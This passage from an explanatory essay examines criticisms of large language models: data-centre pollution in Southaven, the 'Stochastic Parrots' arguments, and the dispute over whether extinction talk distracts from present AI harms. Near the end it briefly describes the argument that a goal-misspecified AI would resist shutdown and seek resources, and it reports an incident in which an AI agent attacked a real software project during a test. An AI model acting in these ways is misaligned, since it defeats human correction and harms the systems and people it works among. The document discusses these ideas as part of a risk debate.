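How much of this harm is due to AI depends partly on where the electricity would otherwise have come from. Per unit of power, the turbines' nitrogen oxides do 3.6 times as much damage as the grid's. But when Qiang and colleagues include sulphur dioxide and soot, the total damage is about equal, because the grid still burns coal. So compared with grid power, the turbines mostly changed who was exposed to the pollution.

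The harm would also have been cheap to avoid. Fourteen of the turbines already have selective catalytic reduction, which removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, and fitting it to the rest would prevent about 88% of the deaths. Gaffney cites an estimate that an AI data centre can earn at least $10 billion a year per gigawatt. A gigawatt of turbines without the equipment causes about $38 million a year in health damage, less than half a percent of that amount.

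But the rules gave xAI little reason to install the equipment. If a turbine stays for one year, each dollar spent on the equipment yields about 18 cents in health benefits. Over 30 years, each dollar yields around $1.50, but less than 30 cents of that goes to Mississippi, the state that allowed the turbines.

xAI's defence is that it did what the regulator told it. In July 2025, as Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports, Mississippi's environmental agency said that the turbines needed no air permits because they sat on trailers and each would stay less than a year. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued. The US Justice Department took xAI's side, arguing that cutting off the power would threaten national security. In late October 2026 a federal judge ruled that the turbines were not exempt and let the case go ahead.

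Turbines also powered Colossus 1, but the evidence of harm there is much thinner. University of Memphis researchers estimate in The Conversation's *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens* that it raised fine-particle pollution in nearby neighbourhoods by about 1%, and satellites showed no significant change. They relied on emissions reported by the company and two days of ground measurements. A separate analysis for TIME found that average nitrogen dioxide levels rose by 3%, but peak levels right around the site rose by 79%.

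Southaven isn't representative of data centres in general, since it ranked first out of 656 places. It may become less unusual, because developers in the United States are planning 189 gigawatts of gas power to supply data centres directly, and nearly half of the proposed equipment is of the more polluting kinds.

### Whose words the models learn

Bender and colleagues next argue that training data drawn from a huge sample of the web is not a fair sample of humanity, though developers often treated it as one, because each step from the writer to the model favours people whose views are already heard more.

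Younger people and people in rich countries are more likely to be online. Some people who get online leave or keep quiet because of harassment. The paper cites cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but left up the accounts that sent the threats. Developers then choose where to collect text. OpenAI built the training data for GPT-2 from pages that Reddit users had linked to. Among American Reddit users, 67% were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that only 8.8–15% were women or girls. Blogs with few incoming links, such as those where older people discuss age discrimination, are less likely to be collected.

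Finally, developers filter the data. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a program to select web pages that resembled GPT-2's data, so the preferences of Reddit's users also shaped the data for a much larger model. The developers of another large dataset removed every page containing one of about 400 "bad" words. Most of the words were about sex, and they included "twink", a slang word for a young gay man, so the filter removed pages by and for gay people along with pornography.

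The Reddit figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it describes the people who chose the links, not those who wrote the pages. A young man can link to an article by an elderly woman. Bender and colleagues also say that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in the training data than in the population, but they give no figures for either. Their argument makes it plausible that the data is skewed but doesn't show by how much.

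"Stochastic Parrots" has better evidence that the skew in the training data reaches the models. BERT associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words, and GPT-3 could produce abusive sentences from harmless prompts. But both are old models trained only to predict text. Companies now train chatbots further on people's ratings of their answers, which can suppress much of this. Dean had complained that the paper ignored research on reducing bias.

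The paper's reply to such assurances is less dated than its examples. Bender and colleagues point out that automated tools that score text for abuse can be biased, giving worse scores to sentences that merely mention a marginalised group. Testers also find only the biases they look for, usually the ones that American law recognises. So a modern chatbot with good scores might still treat some people badly, particularly when a company uses the model where the public can't see it. Bender's 2024 examples include software that rejects a CV because it has learned that people with typically masculine hobbies get hired.

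### Value-lock and documentation debt

A model learns from text written before its training ended, but social attitudes keep changing. Technology built on such a model may keep older, less inclusive views in circulation, a risk Bender and colleagues called "value-lock". As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, for example, Wikipedia's editors wrote more about police shootings and created or revised articles on earlier ones. A model trained before these edits would have learned the older account. They doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up.

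That doubt looks wrong now. The leading companies release new models several times a year, and many chatbots can search the web for recent text. But a new release may reuse much of an older model, and newer data doesn't help a model represent a movement that journalists never covered. "Stochastic Parrots" also warned that text generated by one model would end up in the training data of the next, which could preserve old biases even if companies retrain often.

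Developers build up "documentation debt" when they collect data without recording what is in it, until there is too much to describe afterwards. Bender and colleagues want them to set aside money for documentation at the start and collect only as much as they can document. The documentation would resemble the datasheet for an electronic component, recording where the text came from, whose language it represents and what it is suitable for. It would not require reading all the text, which would have ruled out GPT-3. Its 570 gigabytes come to roughly 95 billion words, which would take one person reading full time about 3,000 years. A team could produce a datasheet for a very large dataset if it did so while collecting.

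Few companies have an incentive to document their data. Gebru told The Markup that if documentation requires five people instead of one, and a product takes three years instead of a month, "it's not going to happen" without regulation. Developers have been disclosing less about their energy use, which suggests that she was right about the incentives.

### Form without meaning

The title comes from the paper's most disputed claim. Bender and colleagues argue that a language pairs forms (sounds or written words) with meanings, and that a language model can't learn the meanings because it sees only the forms. They call it a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", a stochastic parrot, where "stochastic" means governed by probability. Its output can seem to make sense because readers are so used to working out what a writer meant that they do it even when there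 is no writer.

"Stochastic Parrots" also cites evidence from research on BERT, a model that did very well on tests of language understanding. The researchers found that BERT was exploiting accidental clues in the questions, and its advantage disappeared when they removed the clues. Bender and colleagues worried that the field was being "led down the garden path", spending its effort on bigger models that could pass tests without getting any closer to understanding.

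This has failed as a forecast of what language models would be able to do. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* (2026), Sophie Huiberts, who works on optimisation, calls the conjecture one of the field's two big open problems. The disproof passed Lean, a program that checks every logical step, so fluent prose could not have hidden an error. The model also could not have copied the answer, because nobody had found one before.

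A defender of the paper could reply that a formal proof is only form, which Bender and colleagues said these systems can handle. That is a fair point about meaning, and proving theorems can't settle whether the model understands polyhedra. But if manipulating form is enough to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for years, we can infer little about what a model can't do from its lack of meaning. Today's systems also get a lot of training beyond predicting text, including practice on problems with checkable answers, so they no longer quite fit the paper's definition of a language model.

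The paper's warning that readers can be misled by fluent text still holds. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The mistranslation read smoothly, with no sign of an error that might have prompted the police to check it. That system was older and smaller than the models the paper criticises, so the case doesn't show that size is the problem, but a more fluent model could make such errors harder to notice.

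The argument about who is harmed by language models doesn't depend on whether the models understand anything. Logsdon's children would hear the same turbines either way. Because the models are useful, it matters more who gets to use them and who loses work to them than it would if they were useless.

### Who gains and who loses from useful models

The evidence on work is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Neither gap proves that AI was the cause. If it was, the losers so far are mainly young people starting careers in rich countries, some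 of them well educated, rather than the communities "Stochastic Parrots" focused on.

A trial in Sierra Leone, one of the world's poorest countries, is a more direct counterexample. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with Google's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. Google was testing its own product, but the trial was randomised, so the gain is hard to dismiss. It is also hard to reconcile with an overlap of "nearly zero" between those who pay for language models and those who benefit. However, the stronger students gained most, so the tutor may help Sierra Leone's pupils catch up with richer countries while widening the gap within classrooms.

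"Stochastic Parrots" was right that the costs and benefits of large language models fall on different people, but it divided the two groups too sharply, because a poor country can benefit from a model built elsewhere and a graduate in a rich country can be left worse off.

### What the paper recommended

Bender and colleagues asked researchers to weigh the financial cost and environmental impact before starting a project, to choose data deliberately instead of taking whatever was easy to scrape, and to consult the people a system might hurt. They suggested "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. They also wanted more research into methods that don't depend on ever more data, partly because most languages will never have terabytes of text.

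"Stochastic Parrots" recognised that slowing the development of larger language models could hurt some of the people it aimed to protect. For example, better language models improve automatic captions, which help deaf people. The paper suggested that larger models might not be the only way to improve captions. If they were, developers could keep them for that purpose and watermark generated text so that others could detect it.

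The industry kept building larger models, and later results in mathematics make it hard to argue that this was simply a mistake. Bender still prefers small systems built for one purpose, which makes sense for a captioning tool but would have meant giving up much of what general models can now do. The paper's recommendations on consultation and disclosure don't require anyone to give that up. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors also came to rely less on researchers' goodwill. When an open letter called for a pause in AI training in 2023, they responded by asking for regulation that enforces transparency. Gebru had already told The Markup that she wanted a law requiring companies to prove they had assessed a system's impact.

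## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

The quarrel between AI ethics scholars and people who worry about existential risk came to a head in March 2023 over *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that cited "Stochastic Parrots". The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that tries to steer technology away from extreme, large-scale risks, published the letter. By early May, more than 27,000 people had signed it, including Elon Musk and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. They asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused.

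FLI's letter opens with the claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, and a footnote cites 12 works in support, including "Stochastic Parrots". In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, objects that the letter takes questionable ideas for granted. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, replies that citing researchers means only that they endorse the sentence in question. But that is the sentence Mitchell and her colleagues would be least likely to endorse. "Stochastic Parrots" was about the risks of systems that understand nothing, so it can't show what a system with human-competitive intelligence would do.

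On 31 March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied through Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). They agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, such as watermarks for generated media, but thought that fearmongering and hype overshadowed them. They said the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted laws that require companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and that hold them responsible for what their products do. They also pointed out that a footnote gave eugenics as an example of a technology with "potentially catastrophic effects", although eugenics had already harmed people.

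"None" is too strong, because the signatories asked whether machines should flood the world with propaganda, said that such decisions must not be left to "unelected tech leaders", and called for liability when AI causes harm. But they described most of these problems as future ones, and they didn't mention the people who label data. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published the same day as the DAIR reply, lists discrimination, damage to workers and environmental degradation among AI's present harms, and calls present and future risks "not mutually exclusive challenges".

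Bender and Gebru had argued in 2021 against ever larger language models, and now thousands of people were asking companies to stop building larger ones, but the two groups disagreed about the reason. In a tweet quoted in *AI open letter*, Bender wrote that the harms had always been about concentrated power, oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and the natural ecosystem, not about "too powerful AI".

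### Three separate complaints

The DAIR reply and later criticism combine three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The first, the distraction claim, is that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. The second is that talk of extinction exaggerates what AI can do, which helps the companies that sell it. The third is that such talk shifts responsibility from the people who build AI to the machines.

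The claim about exaggeration was stronger in 2023 than it is now that AI has settled famous open problems in mathematics. A separate argument is that talk of extinction helps companies by attracting investment. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examine this in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the growth in generative AI funding, which rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the fear. Uuk works for FLI, so he isn't neutral, but the point is sound.

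Companies' interests also don't predict which side their executives take. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" (Goudarzi, 2023). Nick Clegg, then at Meta, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, said that talk of extinction took attention from more immediate problems. A Google vice president co-wrote one of the fullest statements of this claim. Executives might gain from either position, since warning about distant risks makes a company look responsible and dismissing them lets it avoid some regulation.

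Gebru and colleagues argue that describing software as a mind misleads people into thinking that it acts for itself, when its builders should be accountable. This worry about language is reasonable, but people can believe that a machine is dangerous and still hold its maker responsible, just as they can fear that a dam will burst and still hold its engineers responsible. FLI, for example, addressed its demands to the labs and asked for them to be liable. Evidence that people blame companies less after hearing about rogue AI would support Gebru and colleagues' claim, but the experiments described below didn't measure blame.

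### The ideologies behind the worry

In 2024, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a broader attack on seven movements, which they grouped under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Members range from people who want to enhance humans with technology to people who think our effect on the distant future is among the most important considerations in ethics. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises their argument that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any task as well as a person, grew out of twentieth-century eugenics in Britain and America. Gebru and Torres think that the eugenicists' racism, classism and ableism survive in these movements, and that members use words like "safety" to avoid accountability.

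On this account, those who promise utopia and those who warn of apocalypse belong to one tradition, and both think AGI is the most important thing in the world. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports a related accusation from AI ethics scholars, that extinction is the only AI risk that appeals to elites because it is the only one likely to affect them.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the label identifies some real shared assumptions. Marc Andreessen, an investor who thinks that delaying AI leads to deaths, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, both expect AI to determine the future, just as Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in settling other galaxies. It also isn't strange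 to care about people who don't exist yet, since most of the victims of climate change haven't been born. Brennan thinks that the real disagreement is about facts, and that whether someone worries more about AI or the climate depends on whether they believe AI might kill everyone within 30 years.

Brennan is right about this. If Gebru and Torres have the history right, it may explain why rich donors took up this cause before others, and it is a reason to check whose interests those donors left out. But the history can't show that the risk is small. Eugenicists also helped to found modern statistics, and nobody rejects the correlation coefficient for that reason. Not all critics of the TESCREAL label are on the existential-risk side. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who appear on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* (2025), want a futurism of the left and compare the attack on TESCREAL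 to a conspiracy theory.

### What headlines about extinction do to readers

The distraction claim is about cause and effect, but for two years people mostly asserted or denied it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and half of those in the second were British.

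One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in topic. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

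The extinction headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The capability rating for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the smaller rise was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing. If the distraction claim were true of ordinary readers, this rating should have fallen.

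The second experiment did give the distraction claim some support. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference just missed significance after the adjustment (P = 0.051). But the third experiment, with 4,800 participants instead of 3,000, found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Whichever headlines they had read, participants in that experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

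This does not directly test what the critics fear. Survey participants can rate every risk nine out of ten, because worrying about one doesn't require them to worry less about another, but a newspaper editor has limited space on the front page. The participants also read five headlines on one occasion, which is little evidence of the effect of years of coverage, and none of them was deciding what to fund or which bill to bring to a vote.

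When a survey did force people to choose between messages about AI, those about extinction did poorly. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 Americans that October. Each respondent saw four messages at a time, 15 times, and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Trippenbach and colleagues belong to the AI safety community and want the public to take catastrophic risk seriously, so the result did not favor their own cause.

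Warnings of extinction move so few people that they seem unlikely to crowd out other messages. But inequality was also among the weaker themes, which is a problem for AI ethics scholars because it is central to their case. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people who fear catastrophe should campaign on jobs and children instead. If they do, their worry about extinction will draw attention to some present harms, though perhaps not the ones Crawford or Gebru would choose.

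### Lawmakers, funders and researchers

The best argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is about institutions, so the public may be the wrong place to look for the effect. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that a government can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and money spent on one priority isn't available for another. Calling extinction a global priority therefore implies that something else should wait. They add that rules written for one danger can get in the way of rules for another. For example, banning the open release of models might keep a dangerous system out of the wrong hands, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

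That is true of priorities in general, but it doesn't establish whether existential risk draws attention away from present AI harms or from something unrelated to AI. Concern about one danger of a technology can also make people more interested in its other dangers.

The extinction debate reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament, according to *Big bang, low bar*. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables about risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to other risks. President Biden's executive order on AI, from the same autumn, did cover bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues expect the technology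 lobby and the administration's sympathies to push American policy towards faster development unless the public objects. If they are right, people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms are both losing mainly to supporters of faster development, rather than to each other.

The limited funding figures show no decline in support for work on present harms. The Ford Foundation's 2021 grant to DAIR was worth about $330,000 a year. Its August 2023 grant, which followed months of headlines about extinction, was worth about $550,000 a year. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose from about $110,000 a year to over $440,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. However, these figures end in 2023, and foundations can take a long time to change what they fund.

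An AI governance analyst who leans towards the existential-risk side, and so had a stake in the answer, compared Google searches over the same period. Searches for leading AI ethics scholars and organisations mostly held steady or grew after spring 2023. In a simple statistical model, more searches about existential risk were associated with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and fewer about copyright, while most other effects were close to zero. Some other factor could have caused these correlations.

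Data on what researchers publish give better support to the distraction claim. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics papers. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

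Some of that contrast follows from the definitions. Silva counted a paper as ethics if its main subject was harm to people, such as discrimination, and as safety if it was about controlling or securing highly capable systems, so a paper on racial bias would nearly always count as ethics. By Silva's count, the three conferences devoted to ethics and society also grew, from 138 papers in 2020 to 459 in 2025, slightly faster than the ten conferences together. These figures leave out ethics papers published elsewhere, but they look more like two fields growing at different speeds than like one displacing the other.

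Silva reports that the safety frameworks of leading developers concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most would not oblige the company to act if a model treated Black users worse than others. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. A developer that has to stop for a bioweapon but not for discrimination is giving discrimination lower priority, as the critics say. That would count as distraction only if the companies would otherwise have committed to act on discrimination, and nothing in their history makes that seem likely.

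### Why some people put extinction first

Even if attention is scarce and talk of extinction takes some of it, that is a problem only if extinction deserves less attention than it gets. Tegmark answers that once we're all extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter", a remark Silva quotes disapprovingly.

Richards and colleagues compare this argument to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is. The comparison is unfair because the argument doesn't depend on an infinite loss or a minuscule probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, not counting future generations, and the median estimate in a survey of machine-learning researchers cited by Hoes and Gilardi was 5%. Such estimates deserve little trust, but someone who wants to ignore the risk has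 to believe that the true figure is far lower or that nothing useful can be done about it.

Swoboda and colleagues describe an argument for fearing extinction that starts from the difficulty of saying exactly what we want. King Midas, for example, got the golden touch he asked for and then couldn't eat. An AI with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. If it were much cleverer than people, they might be unable to correct it.

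Richards and colleagues reply that AI depends on us for electricity, chips and minerals, so it couldn't do without us until machines ran the whole economy. People would have many chances to intervene long before then, including during the construction of data centres, which "do not build themselves". This is a sensible point about speed, but it assumes somebody will step in. In Southaven, xAI was running dozens of gas turbines well before a judge ruled that they weren't exempt from air permits. A society that is slow to stop an AI company from polluting a neighbourhood may also be slow to stop one over a more speculative risk.

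Loss of control has also become less hypothetical. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute describes how an AI agent attacked a real software project during a test, but caused no harm. Richards and colleagues could rightly object that this is far from extinction.

Many of the same rules would help with both kinds of risk. FLI asked for watermarks, liability, audits and new regulators, and Gebru and colleagues asked for watermarks, liability and disclosure. A regulator who knows what went into a model can more easily find its biases and dangerous abilities. Some rules, such as restrictions on open models, are exceptions, but people who worry only about present harms also disagree with each other about particular rules.

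### Small harms that add up

Some scholars reject the choice between present harms and existential risk. In *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligent system causes one sudden catastrophe, from "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society until it can't recover from a shock. Manipulation might wear down trust in elections while automation unsettles the economy and hackers find more ways into the power grid. A country could survive any one of these, but together they might turn a crisis it would once have survived into an irreversible collapse.

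Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the pause letter also cited, told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to worsen existential threats, because the systems people already use can influence decisions about nuclear war and climate change. She was among the experts who objected to the letter, but she accepted that existential risk is real.

If Kasirzadeh is right, work on present harms is also work on existential risk, and the claim that one distracts from the other is much weaker. But her account needs evidence that these harms do reinforce one another and that the damage would be permanent. Societies have survived wars, depressions and plagues that did far more damage than AI has done so far. Her account also covers some of the harms that AI ethics scholars study better than others. Disinformation and concentrated power are easy to connect to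 the collapse of civilisation, but a data labeller's pay in Nairobi and a child's asthma in Southaven are not. A government that acted only on harms that might end civilisation would address neither the pay nor the asthma.

Others share both concerns without treating one as a cause of the other. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the US government's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, has called for governments to address both. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, that they take long-term risks seriously but want the debate to centre on who is accountable for AI rather than on superintelligence. They agree with the DAIR reply about responsibility but do not claim, as it does, that the long-term danger is imaginary.
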